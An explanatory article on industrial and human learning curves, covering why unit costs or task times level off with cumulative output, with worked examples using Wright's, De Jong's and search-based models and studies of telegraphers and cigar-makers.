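# Plateaus and flattening of industrial learning curves

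## What a learning curve is and what counts as a plateau

A learning curve relates the number of units a producer has already made to the labour or money it needs to make the next one. In most manufacturing the curve slopes downward, so the hundredth aircraft of a type takes fewer hours than the tenth. Engineers, economists and military cost estimators have studied the pattern since the 1930s, because a curve that keeps its shape lets them forecast the cost of future units. They also call it a progress function, an experience curve or an improvement curve. In the simplest mathematical form of the curve, hours per unit keep falling for as long as production lasts. In many production records, however, hours drop steeply during the first months and then seem to level off. Writers on the subject have disagreed for decades about how often this levelling off is real and what causes it.

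### Wright's formula

The founding result dates from 1936, when T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, plotted the cost of airplanes against their order of production. Cost fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and the curve became a straight line when he put both axes on logarithmic scales. His evidence was thin by later standards. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40.

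The straight line corresponds to the formula

y = a·x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, the number of units made since production began; y is the labour hours (or cost) per unit; a is the hours for the first unit; and b is a positive number that sets how steeply the hours fall. (Some authors write the exponent as plus b and let b be negative.) Doubling x always multiplies y by 2^(−b), because a·(2x)^(−b) divided by a·x^(−b) is 2^(−b). This multiplier is called the progress ratio, and it gives the unit cost after a doubling as a share of the unit cost before it.

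With a progress ratio of 80%, which estimators call an 80% curve, b is about 0.32. If unit 1 takes 100 hours, unit 2 takes 80, unit 4 takes 64, unit 8 takes 51 and unit 1,000 takes about 11. Reducing the hours by a fifth requires one more unit after unit 1, but another 1,000 units after unit 1,000.

The 80% figure became a convention through the aircraft industry. Dos Reis, in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, a 1977 doctoral dissertation, traces it to an analysis of 118 American military aircraft models of the Second World War, whose pooled labour hours per pound of airframe fell along a 79.7% curve. The slope varies with the type of work. According to *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), an article for managers, operations that are three-quarters assembly and one-quarter machine work run at about 80%, an even mix at about 85%, and work that is three-quarters machining at about 90%.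 Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, reports ratios from 55% to 108% across more than a hundred studies. A ratio above 100% means that cost rose with experience.

Wright did not call his result a learning curve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright's 1936 paper and finds that only one is unambiguously learning by the organisation; the others are also consistent with ordinary economies of scale. The name "learning curve" therefore implies an explanation that the formula does not require. People can agree that the records form a straight line on logarithmic paper while disagreeing about whether learning caused it and who learned.

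### Unit curves and average curves

Wright's y is usually read as the average hours of all the aircraft built so far, which estimators call a cumulative-average curve. J. R. Crawford, who worked at Lockheed, later found the same constant percentage in the hours of each individual aircraft, which gives a unit curve. The formula is the same for both, and only the meaning of y changes. The unit curve is more common among American defence estimators, as Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues note in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves* (2025), and Harris (1963) found that it fitted British aero-engine work better than the cumulative-average curve did.

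The label "80% curve" can thus describe two different sets of unit times. On a unit curve that starts at 100 hours, unit 2 takes 80. On a cumulative-average curve with the same start, the first two units average 80 hours, so together they take 160 and unit 2 takes 60. Unit 1,000 takes about 11 hours on the unit curve and about 7 on the cumulative-average curve.

The choice between unit hours and a cumulative average matters when looking for a plateau, because the average still includes the slow early units. Suppose a plant takes 100 hours to build its first unit, follows an 80% unit curve through unit 100, and then stops improving. Its cumulative average will keep falling after unit 100, even though each new unit takes the same number of hours.

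| Units made | Hours for the latest unit | Average hours of all units so far | The same average had the 80% curve continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 200 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| 400 | 22.7 | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| 800 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 17.0 |

There is no improvement between units 100 and 200, yet the average still drops by 15%, compared with 19% on the unbroken curve. An analyst who saw only the averages would probably dismiss the difference as noise. The average keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts but never reaches 22.7. McCarthy's *In Search of the Production Steady State* (2020), a paper for professional cost estimators, therefore argues that a steady state (the estimator's name for the plateau after a start-up) can never truly begin on Wright's cumulative average, and uses the unit curve instead.

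### Three meanings of "levelling off"

People say a learning curve has levelled off in three different situations, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the mildest case, the curve has not changed. Any curve of Wright's form looks nearly flat at its right-hand end on ordinary axes, because each further saving of the same percentage requires more output than the last. A plant that has made 10,000 units and makes 1,000 a year will take ten years to double its cumulative output. If it stays on an 80% curve, hours per unit fall by 20% over that decade, or about 2.2% a year on average, with a drop of roughly 3% in the first year and 1.6% in the tenth. The next doubling takes twenty years and yields about 1.1% a year. A manager who remembers hours falling by 20% in a matter of weeks would reasonably feel that progress had stopped, although each doubling still reduces hours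 per unit by 20%.

On an ordinary chart, the capacity of one refinery's fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, rose quickly in the early years and slowly later. *Profit from the Learning Curve* shows the same record replotted on logarithmic axes, as days needed to process 100,000 barrels against cumulative barrels. The points then scatter around a straight line with a slope of about 90%.

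The distinction also explains an apparent contradiction in the business literature. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) built its consulting practice around the claim that costs fall 20–30% with each doubling of accumulated production, "without limit". BCG also held that when a product's output stops growing, the yearly decline in cost slows towards zero. Both statements can be true of the same curve. On an 80% curve, costs fall by a steady 3% a year if accumulated output grows by 10% a year. If yearly output is constant, the annual decline shrinks towards zero even though the curve itself hasn't changed.

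Flattening means that the saving per doubling of cumulative output itself shrinks, say from 20% to 15% and then to 10%, so the line bends even on logarithmic axes. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, a study for the RAND Corporation, examined whether the conventional straight line describes airframe costs accurately, and later estimators have proposed formulas with a built-in cost floor to reproduce such a bend. Costs still fall along a flattening curve, but more slowly than a straight line through the early points would predict.

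A plateau is a stronger condition still, in which further units bring no measurable improvement and the line is level on any axes. McCarthy gives the example of a commercial ground-vehicle line where hours per vehicle fell along an 85% curve for the first 200 units. From unit 201 to unit 538 they averaged 364, with individual vehicles between 338 and 389. An unbroken 85% curve would have cut hours by about a fifth over that stretch, so ordinary scatter in the data cannot account for the missing improvement. The chart looks level, and McCarthy's formal tests for a steady state support that reading.

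The vehicle line was unusually easy to interpret because its cumulative output grew to more than two and a half times its initial value during the level stretch. Established plants rarely see that much growth. In the plant with 10,000 units behind it, three more years of production bring the total to 13,000, at which point an unbroken 80% curve would be only 8% below a plateau. A change in product mix could mask a difference of that size. Much of the disagreement over plateaus in mature production arises because the later an alleged plateau begins, the longer it takes to distinguish it from a curve that is still falling.

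Whether hours level off, and when, can greatly change a labor estimate. McCarthy works through an order for 1,000 army vehicles. The first vehicle takes 1,000 hours, and later ones follow an 85% curve. If hours keep falling throughout, the order takes 257,918 hours. If they level off at unit 50, it takes 405,155, or 57% more. A plateau that starts at unit 500 adds only 3.9%, so an estimator loses little on this contract by missing a late plateau but badly underprices it by missing an early one.

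Level data can also suggest a plateau when improvement is continuing. *Profit from the Learning Curve* describes a refinery whose maintenance hours declined from 1949 and appeared to level off by 1956, but the 1958 figure was back on the earlier trend. One later point is weak evidence that the trend resumed, but it shows how a pause can be mistaken for a plateau. McCarthy describes another problem in weapons production, where the customer keeps adding features. Workers may be getting faster at every task while each vehicle requires more tasks, so the two effects can cancel out and leave the curve level.

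### Who learns, and with what

So far x has meant the output of one plant or production line, but the same formula applies to a single worker repeating a task, a firm with several plants, or an entire industry. *Profit from the Learning Curve* plots a fairly regular decline in the labour needed per barrel in American refining since 1860 against the total number of barrels refined. Lapré adds teams, whose members learn who is best at which role. These curves need not level off at the same time. A new worker in an old plant is on the steep early part of a personal curve while the plant is far along its own, and a plant can go years without improving while its industry improves by building better plants.

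The more important distinction is whether the product and process stay fixed. McCarthy takes it from Stephan Konz, who wrote a textbook on work design. Konz calls improvement "individual learning" when the product design, tools and equipment stay constant, and "organizational learning" when it comes from changing the design, tools or methods. These names are a little awkward, since a whole workforce can do individual learning in this sense. "Fixed-process learning" and "changing-process learning" are plainer terms.

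Konz gives the example of a novice golfer who plays the same course every day with a driver, a 5-iron and a putter. The first round takes 135 strokes and the second 127, and over the year the score settles at around 100. If the golfer then buys a 7-iron and a sand wedge, any further change in the score is no longer the effect of repetition alone.

The vehicle line went through the same sequence. Hours jumped at unit 539 because the plant had installed a new machine, which the staff needed a few days to learn. Hours then settled at a lower level than before because the station needed fewer people. Learning with the original equipment stopped at unit 201, but for the plant as a whole, which could buy new machines, learning paused for 338 vehicles.

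Whether to expect a plateau depends on how the learning curve is defined. McCarthy's strict definition holds the workforce, tools, production rate and scope of work constant, and under that definition a system that really stays constant must eventually reach a steady state. *Profit from the Learning Curve* counts tool engineers and technical staff among the learners and argues that further improvement is always possible as long as people look for it. Dos Reis also takes the broad view, holding that the gains come mostly from managers, engineers and maintenance staff solving problems, and rarely from direct workers mastering a manual task. Two authors can therefore agree on the data but interpret a level line differently, one as the natural end of practice and the other as a failure to keep changing the process.

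Lapré credits Levy (1965) with distinguishing autonomous learning, which comes from doing the work, from induced learning, which comes from deliberate effort such as engineering projects or training. Training counts as induced learning even if the tools stay the same. If an operator thinks of a better fixture during a shift, that is autonomous learning, even though it changes the process.

Some of the fall in cost may not be learning in any of these senses. Cumulative output and the rate of output usually rise together early in a product's life, so a plant's unit costs can fall because it is running faster and spreading its fixed costs. Mishina notes that most statistical studies can hardly separate the two effects. Ahern and colleagues tried to do so for 68 US Air Force aircraft programmes by adding the production rate to the formula, which reduced the typical error of the fitted curves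 by about a tenth on average. They say that scale effects of this kind have no memory, meaning that they last only as long as the production rate does. When the rate stops growing, that part of the decline in cost stops too, even though workers have not forgotten anything or reached the limit of their skill.

In 1977, Dos Reis listed "When Does Learning End?" among the field's open problems, as a question that had drawn much argument but little empirical research. A learning curve can level off for several reasons, and the chart alone does not distinguish them. Workers may have removed all the slack from a fixed task. Engineers may have no further changes worth making, or nobody may be paying them to look for any. Or the curve may still hold, but the plant's cumulative output now takes longer to double.

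## Theories of why repetition stops paying

Under Wright's formula, hours per unit never stop falling, so explaining a plateau requires adding something to it. Engineers and economists have variously added a machine that runs at one speed, a component that hardly improves, a limited stock of possible methods, or a limit to what anyone can learn from one product. Some of these additions produce a plateau, others only make the saving per doubling of cumulative output shrink, and one well-known model of trial and error reproduces Wright's straight line.

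### Work that practice cannot shorten

The simplest addition is a fixed amount of time. De Jong introduced it in 1957 while working on time standards, the official times that factories use to plan production work. Even skilled operatives go on getting faster over very long periods, so a standard based on an early time-study soon goes out of date. His formula is

y = a[M + (1 − M)x^(−b)]

M, the incompressible part, is the share of the first unit's time that repetition cannot remove. Suppose the first unit takes an hour, including 15 minutes in which the worker waits for an oven to cure a component. Practice can shorten the other 45 minutes but not the cure, so M is 0.25.

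If the 45 minutes of handwork follow an 80% curve, unit 1,000 takes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.108, or 33%, of the first unit's time. It would take 11% if the whole job followed that curve. The job can never take less than 15 minutes, so the gain can never exceed fourfold. If the whole job followed the 80% curve, the gain would pass fourfold at about unit 75.

De Jong's curve flattens from the start. Going from unit 1 to unit 2 cuts the time per unit by 15%, from 100 to 200 by about 8%, from 1,000 to 2,000 by about 5%, and from 10,000 to 20,000 by less than 3%. The saving never reaches zero, so strictly the formula gives no plateau. But after 10,000 units the one-hour job takes a little over 17 minutes, and further production can save only about two more minutes, an improvement that day-to-day variation would hide.

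The bend is easy to miss early on, when a forecast matters most. An estimator who draws a straight line through units 1 and 8 of this job will see an 86% curve and expect unit 1,000 to take 22% of the first unit's time. It will take about 33%. The result also depends on whether the formula is applied to unit hours or average hours. Johnson (2016), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Curve Models and Factors*, a US Air Force master's thesis, states De Jong's formula for the cumulative average. In that version, the same numbers give about 30% for unit 1,000 itself, and the floor stays at 25%.

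Automated work is not necessarily incompressible, because technicians can raise a machine's speed or find a resin that cures faster. *Profit from the Learning Curve* gives a rule of thumb that work consisting mostly of machining follows a curve of about 90%, which implies that machine-paced operations improve too, only more slowly. Johnson describes M as running from zero for fully manual work to one for fully automated work, reasoning that robots do not learn, but M stays fixed only while the process does. A plant that buys a better oven moves to a new curve with a lower floor.

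Tests on aircraft have given De Jong's formula modest support. Johnson compared it with Wright's curve on the integration, assembly and checkout hours of one Air Force surveillance aircraft and found no clear winner, though Wright's curve was more accurate unless M was very low. Moore's earlier study of the F-15 fighter, which Johnson set out to extend, had also favoured De Jong's formula only for values of M up to about 0.1. Both analysts had to assume values for M because nobody had measured it. One would expect a low value anyway, because final assembly is mostly handwork. Johnson also found that Wright's curve did better early in production and the other curves did better later. A small fixed part would produce that pattern, but so would several other causes of flattening.

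### Parts that learn at different rates

A product's total cost can flatten even if no part of that cost has a minimum. Suppose the first unit needs 80 hours of assembly, which follows an 80% curve, and 20 hours of machining, which follows a 95% curve. Both times keep falling indefinitely, as Wright's formula predicts.

| Units made | Assembly hours | Machining hours | Total hours | Machining share | Saving on the next doubling |
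|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 20% | 17.0% |
| 10 | 38.1 | 16.9 | 55.0 | 31% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 18.2 | 14.2 | 32.4 | 44% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 58% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 71% | 9.3% |

Each doubling of cumulative output cuts assembly hours by 20% and machining hours by 5%. The reduction in total hours is the average of these two rates, weighted by each part's current share of the hours. As assembly's share shrinks, the reduction in the total falls from 17% towards 5%. The curve flattens but never levels off, because machining hours keep falling.

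Wright's formula cannot hold exactly for both a product and all its parts unless every part has the same progress ratio. If the parts' costs follow straight lines with different slopes on logarithmic axes, their sum always follows a curve that bends upward. If one part does not improve at all, the sum becomes De Jong's formula, with M equal to that part's share of the first unit's cost. In their review of learning curves for energy technologies, *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021) give this as the simplest component-based curve.

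Ouassou and colleagues give the example of the electrolyser, a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. In one type, the metal plates between the cells initially make up 51% of a cell's cost, and analysts expect the plates to get 18% cheaper with each doubling of output. After a thousandfold increase in output, the plates account for only 24%. Because the most expensive components also get cheaper fastest, the overall saving per doubling shrinks as production grows. This projection depends on the learning rates assumed for each component, and Ouassou and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a published learning rate is often as large as the rate itself.

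Purchased inputs can also flatten a learning curve. One study found that the investment cost of electrolysis plants fell by about 18% with each doubling of experience, with a wide margin of error, while the cost of producing hydrogen hardly changed. Most of the production cost is the natural gas, coal or electricity used, and building more plants has little effect on the prices of those inputs.

The weak point of the component argument is that it takes each component's progress ratio as given. A manager who sees that machining now takes 58% of the hours will probably move engineers there from assembly, and designers may eliminate the machined part. If effort goes where the cost is, the slower-improving component may start to improve faster as its share of the cost grows, and the total need not flatten as it does in the table.

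### Improvement as a search for better methods

De Jong's formula and the component argument both start from Wright's curve, so neither explains why such a curve exists. Muth (1986) complained in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* that existing theories either disagreed with the main facts or assumed the pattern they needed to explain. His theory starts from a fixed pool of possible ways to make a product, each with its own cost. The plant tries methods from the pool at random and switches only when it finds a cheaper one.

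A simple case shows how this produces a power law. In it, possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the starting cost is 1. If the current cost is c, the chance that a random method is cheaper is also c, so half of all trials succeed at a cost of 0.5 but only one in a hundred at 0.01. A successful trial halves the cost on average, since the new cost can fall anywhere between 0 and c. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many trials as the previous one. The average cost after t trials is exactly 1/(1 + t), which soon becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes with a progress ratio of 50%.

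Muth noted that random search also explains three patterns that Wright's formula leaves out: improvement is slower at the very beginning than the later trend would suggest, individual gains are irregular, and cost reduction eventually stops.

A 50% curve is much steeper than most factories achieve. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, obtained more realistic slopes by splitting the product or process into components that depend on one another. A plant that replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, may also have to change its floor plan and loading racks. In their model, each trial picks one component and gives new random costs to it and to the d − 1 others that depend on it. The plant accepts the change only if it lowers the total cost of those d components.

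The exponent of the resulting curve comes from the chance that a trial succeeds, which requires all d new costs to be small at once. If the current cost is c, the chance that one random cost is as low as c is proportional to c, so the chance that all d of them are is proportional to c^d. If d is 3, halving the cost makes success an eighth as likely. McNerney and colleagues use a number γ (gamma) to allow for good methods being scarcer or more plentiful, which changes the chance for one component from c to c^γ, and the chance for all d of them to c^(γd).

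When a trial does succeed, it removes on average a constant percentage of the cost, so the amount saved is proportional to c. Multiplying the chance of success by the amount saved gives the average fall in cost per trial:

dc/dt = −K·c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. This equation implies that c^(−γd) rises by the same amount with every trial, so after many trials c^(−γd) is proportional to t. The cost itself is then proportional to t^(−1/(γd)), which is Wright's formula with

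b = 1/(γd)

The progress ratio is 50% if γd is 1, 79% if γd is 3 (close to the conventional 80% curve), and 89% if γd is 6. It depends on how many components have to change together, not on the total number of components, which affects only how long the slow start lasts.

On average, this model yields neither a plateau nor a flattening after the slow start. The straight line depends on the assumption that the pool contains methods with costs all the way down to zero, so better methods get rarer but never run out. That is hard to believe of a physical product. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, points out that every economic activity must use up some energy that could have done useful work, so there is at least a thermodynamic cost that no method can remove.

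Giving each component a minimum cost adds a hard lower bound to the derivation. A trial succeeds if the new costs of d components sum to less than their old costs. Both sums include the same d minimums, which cancel, so only the cost above the minimum matters. If good methods become rarer towards the minimum as they previously did towards zero, this excess follows the same power law as before. The total cost is then the sum of all the minimums plus a shrinking excess. Except for the slow start, this is De Jong's formula, derived from trial and error instead of a machine's fixed cycle.

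Such a floor has little influence while cost is far above it. On an 80% curve with a floor at 5% of the first unit's cost, the next doubling still saves 18% when cost has fallen to half its initial level. When cost has fallen to a tenth, half of what remains is floor, and the next doubling saves only 10%. Pueyo likewise notes that a power law with a floor cannot at first be distinguished from an ordinary power law. A long straight record therefore cannot rule out a floor well below the last recorded cost.

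A learning curve flattens when the plant approaches a floor without reaching it. A true plateau requires a best method that the plant can find. If one trial in 500 finds it, the plant will need 500 trials on average, and trials after that discovery will bring no improvement. A plant may stop much earlier because the next trial costs more than it is likely to save, but that does not mean that no better methods remain.

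McNerney and colleagues show another way a curve can level off. In real designs, some components depend on many others and some on few. Each component has a smallest group of components that must change together for it to improve. The component with the largest such group limits how fast total cost falls in the long run. In one simulated design with seven components, the worst component could change only in a group of four, and the next worst in a group of two. As the other components became cheaper, the worst one came to account for most of the cost. Total cost then fell in sudden large drops separated by long level stretches. An observer would see a plateau during a level stretch, though the next successful trial would end it.

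The model has acknowledged limits. It holds the links between components fixed, whereas engineers often make progress by changing them. It also assumes that people try things at random, but a competent engineer draws on science and earlier failures. Finally, t counts trials, so cumulative output is a good stand-in only if the number of trials per unit stays about the same. If a plant stops experimenting but keeps producing, hours will level off against output even though the relation between cost and trials has not changed.

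Search models also suggest that an exhausted pool of possibilities can be refilled. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as search in a given distribution of possibilities and basic research as whatever shifts that distribution. With constant effort on both, technology in the long run improves only as fast as basic knowledge does. More applied research narrows the gap between practice and knowledge but does not change the long-run rate.

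### New problems in growth theory

Growth economists reached a similar position, although they were asking why productivity had kept rising. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, Kenneth Arrow argued that people learn by solving problems during production, and that repeating essentially the same problem brings sharply diminishing returns, so steady improvement requires a steady supply of new problems. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, notes that Arrow was also struck by Wright's finding, which Arrow wrote as labour hours proportional to N^(−1/3) for the Nth airframe, a 79% curve. Wright's result seemed to suggest that people do learn by building more of the same thing.

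Arrow dealt with the tension by measuring experience in cumulative investment instead of cumulative output, because each new machine changes the conditions of work and so brings new problems. In his model, the labour needed to work with a machine falls as a power of the machine's serial number, counted from the first machine ever made, and stays fixed after installation. The model therefore implies that a plant that keeps its machines is on a plateau from the first day, while an economy that keeps investing moves along a straight line. Arrow also cited the Horndal steelworks, where productivity rose for years with hardly any new investment, although his model cannot explain such gains.

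How soon repetition stops producing improvement depends on how varied the work is. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, defines the level of learning as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered and not forgotten. Suppose each unit presents one of 100 equally common situations, and the worker masters each situation on first meeting it. After 100 units the worker is ready for about 63% of what comes next, and after 500 units for more than 99%. The curve is an exponential that levels off quickly. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, improvement slows but continues because unfamiliar situations keep turning up, and the curve can be a power law.

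Novikov also shows that forgetting can create a plateau without any technical limit. Suppose all situations are equally common, and a worker masters one with probability 0.3 when the chance arises and loses it with probability 0.1. The expected share of situations mastered then settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. At that level gains and losses balance, so more practice of the same kind does not raise it.

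Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, took the idea of diminishing returns further by assuming that experience making one product by one process can yield only a finite gain. Growth theorists call this bounded learning. Learning is rapid after a process is invented, then slows and perhaps stops as producers approach its physical limit. Young thought only bounded learning could account for history. For millennia, European farmers used a harness that choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. Chinese technology advanced impressively until the mid-thirteenth century, then hardly moved for about six hundred years, even though production continued.

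Young shows that ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to explain stagnation. Suppose productivity rises with cumulative output to the power 1/3, as in Arrow's version of Wright's law, and the workforce grows by 1% a year. Cumulative output then doubles at regular intervals, and productivity rises by 0.5% a year forever. China's population grew enormously during its centuries of stagnation, so under Wright's law its technology should have kept improving. If learning is bounded, it need not have. The evidence is indirect, though, because many things besides exhausted learning could hold back a whole civilisation's technology, and the Chinese case cannot show whether any particular workshop had run out of things to learn.

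Young's model lines up all possible goods by technical sophistication, s. At any moment learning is complete for goods up to some point T. In a version with 100 hours as the scale, the labour needed per unit is

100·e^(−s) for goods up to T, and 100·e^(s − 2T) for goods beyond T

When T is 1, good 1 is mature and takes 37 hours, while the newer good 2 takes 100. T rises as workers gain experience with goods they have not yet fully mastered. When T reaches 2, good 2 takes 13.5 hours, and its labour requirement falls no further. A new product therefore starts out needing more labour than the mature product it will replace and ends up needing less. Young's historical example is the steam engine, which was mainly a mine pump in 1765. In 1869 waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48% of the primary power in American manufacturing.

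Each product in this model has a true plateau, so the economy can grow only as long as someone keeps inventing new ones. Learning in one industry spills over to others, but a product that has reached its bound generates no more learning. If invention stops, every existing product eventually reaches its bound and growth falls to zero. Young finds that this happens when the market is too small, or invention too expensive, for an inventor to recover the cost. How fast workers learn makes no difference in that case. In a very large market, inventors hold patents on goods that nobody can yet make at a reasonable cost, and a subsidy for invention does not raise the rate of growth. Young's example of a technology ahead of its time is Charles Babbage's mechanical computer of about 1832, which needed far more precise engineering than British workshops could manage.

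Young assumes the finite bound and defends it as intuitively reasonable. He observes that several early studies of factory learning had argued for a bound without formally testing for one. He also cites a later study of British steel rails that found no significant learning in the last 25 of its 50 years of data. His bound applies only to knowledge that producers pick up by accident while making things, which corresponds to autonomous learning. He is willing to believe that deliberate attempts to learn from production could sustain progress, since he regards them as a form of research. Solow (1997), in *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, combines continuous improvement on the factory floor with a separate stream of discrete innovations. In his model, continuous improvement does not depend on new inventions as it does in Young's.

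### Observations that would separate the explanations

Two of these explanations can fit the same record almost equally well. The two-part product in the table above has no floor, but a De Jong curve with an incompressible part of about 9% and a progress ratio of 81.5% for the rest matches it at units 1, 10 and 1,000. At unit 100, the De Jong curve gives 32.2 hours and the two-part product 32.4. The two differ by only 4% at unit 10,000, and by more than a quarter at unit 1,000,000, which few manufacturers of complex products ever reach. Novikov finds more generally that different mechanisms generate curves of the same shape.

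Separate records for each operation would help much more than a longer record of the total. If the slow part of the two-part product is level when plotted alone, it is a floor of De Jong's kind. If it is still falling by 5% per doubling, the total has no floor and will keep improving. The explanations also differ in what should restart improvement once a curve has levelled off:

| Explanation | Long-run curve for an unchanged product | What should restart improvement |
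|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine time (De Jong) | Flattens towards a floor | A faster machine |
| Slow component (Ouassou and colleagues) | Flattens towards the slow component's own curve | Redesign of that component |
| Search with no floor (McNerney and colleagues) | Straight, sometimes with level stretches | More trials |
| Search in an exhausted pool (Muth) | Plateau | New methods from outside the pool |
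| Forgetting that offsets learning (Novikov) | Plateau | Better retention of skills |
| Bounded learning (Young) | Plateau | A new product or process |

A plant that logged its experiments, including the failures, could also look for a cost floor directly. Successful changes become rarer over time whether or not there is a floor, but the percentage of cost that each one saves shrinks only near a floor, where there is less left to remove. A plant whose occasional successes still save as large a percentage as before has probably not reached a limit. If a plant runs no trials, it has not tested whether there is one. Few production records contain this information, since accountants record the hours a method took but rarely the methods the plant tried and rejected.

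Bounded learning is the hardest of these explanations to test. Unlike Wright's formula, Young's assumption implies that hours eventually stop falling if the product, machines and methods stay the same. A fair test therefore needs a plant that made the same product with the same equipment through several doublings of cumulative output. It also needs evidence of whether anyone was deliberately trying to improve the process, because Young would count gains from such efforts as research, so they would not contradict his bound.

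## People repeating the same task

Few plants keep conditions fixed long enough to test whether learning has a limit. Studies of one person repeating one task come closer, because an experimenter can hold the task and tools constant and count every repetition. Psychologists have run such studies since the 1890s, and they soon began to argue about whether the plateaus they recorded were real.

### Telegraph operators

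William Bryan and Noble Harter studied people learning Morse telegraphy. Harter, a graduate student at Indiana University who had worked for many years as a railroad telegrapher, ran the experiments under Bryan's direction until August 1894. Telegraphy suited the purpose because skill in sending and in receiving can each be measured in letters per minute. Their first report, published in 1897, followed student operators through weekly tests. Sending speed rose quickly and then levelled off smoothly. Receiving speed rose more slowly and stopped rising for some weeks just short of the speed a main-line job required. Students who kept practising then began to gain again.

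*Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (1899) explained the plateau in terms of "a hierarchy of habits". A beginner works out one letter at a time from the dots and dashes. With practice, letters become automatic, and the learner starts to hear whole words and eventually phrases. Bryan and Harter thought that receiving speed stops rising when letter recognition is about as fast as it will get but still takes up the learner's attention, leaving none for words. On this account, the learner is still improving during a plateau, but the improvement does not show up in the speed test.

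Later researchers had trouble finding the plateau. Fred Keller, an American psychologist who had worked on training wartime radio operators in Morse code, reviewed the later evidence in *The Phantom Plateau* (1958) and concluded that plateaus were not a regular feature of learning the code. Bryan and Harter had drawn their curves from very few learners, and a few weeks without progress can have many causes, including boredom and harder test messages. The idea that people learn to handle larger units has held up better than the plateau that prompted it.

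The choice of scale can also make part of a learning curve look flat. Novikov notes that a curve changes shape when an analyst plots speed instead of its reciprocal, time. If the time per item falls exponentially from 100 seconds to 10, output per minute rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off. A reader of the output chart might mistake the slow start for a plateau, although the time per item is falling fastest then. This cannot explain the telegraph plateau, which came in the middle of training, but it matters for factories that chart output per hour.

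Psychologists distinguish a plateau, which a learner can leave, from an asymptote, the limit that performance approaches. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a review of the dispute, holds that the two call for different questions and remedies. It also describes a later worry about experts who settle at a stable level well below what they could achieve. Applied researchers blamed the design of the systems these experts used, while basic researchers blamed the experts' training. Under either explanation, an experienced person's steady performance is weak evidence that they have reached their limit.

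### Cigars and candy boxes

Few laboratory studies last long enough to show much about industrial work, where a worker may repeat a movement millions of times. The best-known study covering that much practice is *A Theory of the Acquisition of Speed-Skill* (1959), in which the British psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman compared cigar-machine operators whose experience ranged from about ten thousand cigars to more than ten million. The time per cigar fell over roughly the first three million cigars, or about two years of work, and then levelled off close to the machine's minimum cycle time.

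That level stretch is a clear case of De Jong's incompressible part. The machine limited the operators' speed, so Crossman's data do not show how fast they could have become with a quicker one. The data do show how long people can keep getting faster with practice, even in a job that looks simple. Crossman's explanation resembles Muth's later search theory, in that a worker starts with many ways of making each movement and gradually favours the quicker ones.

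Crossman compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for years. The operators who had made ten million cigars were those who had stayed, so if slow operators tended to leave, the comparison overstates how much any one person improved. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a 2026 study of Chinese classrooms, addresses the same problem. Pupils' average accuracy on a given pitch rose from 65.6% at the first practice to 72.7% at the thirtieth, but fewer than 12% of the practice records ran that long. The researchers therefore recalculated the curve using only the records that reached thirty practices.

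*Profit from the Learning Curve* describes a worker who assembled candy boxes by hand and kept improving along a learning curve for 16 years and 16 million boxes. The case comes from a 1952 magazine article by Glen Ghormley. That output averages a million boxes a year, or one every seven seconds if the assembler worked about 2,000 hours a year.

About 24 doublings separate the first box from the sixteen-millionth. On an 80% curve the first box would have taken about 25 minutes, which is hard to believe of a candy box. On a 90% curve it would have taken about a minute and a half. If a single line fitted the whole record, it was probably no steeper than a 90% curve. On a 90% curve the assembler would have become only about 1% faster in the sixteenth year and 10% faster over the last eight. A slightly better glue or a change in the piece rate could produce gains of that size, and the article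 does not report whether the box, materials and pay stayed the same. The case is good evidence that one worker improved for many years, but poor evidence of the exact shape of the curve near its end.

### The power law against the exponential

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made the power law a standard finding in psychology. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981) they gathered practice data from very different tasks, cigar-making among them, and argued that one formula fitted nearly all. In its simpler version, the time for the Nth repetition is

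T = A + B·N^(−C)

A is the floor, B is the gap between the first attempt and the floor, and C sets how fast the gap closes. With A at zero this is Wright's formula. The rival is an exponential curve,

T = A + B·e^(−cN)

Exponential and power curves both have a floor, but learners approach it at different rates. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment*, a study of people practising with simulated mechanical objects, explains the difference by the share of the remaining gap that each repetition closes. On an exponential curve, this share is constant. If a learner closes 20% of the remaining gap each time, less than 1% of the original gap is left after 21 repetitions. On a power curve, the share shrinks to about C/N at the Nth repetition, where C is the curve's exponent. With the exponent of an 80% curve, a learner closes about 3% of the remaining gap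 at the tenth repetition and 0.3% at the hundredth, and needs more than a million repetitions to close 99% of the original gap. An exponential learner therefore effectively reaches a plateau, but a power-law learner may still be approaching one at the end of a career.

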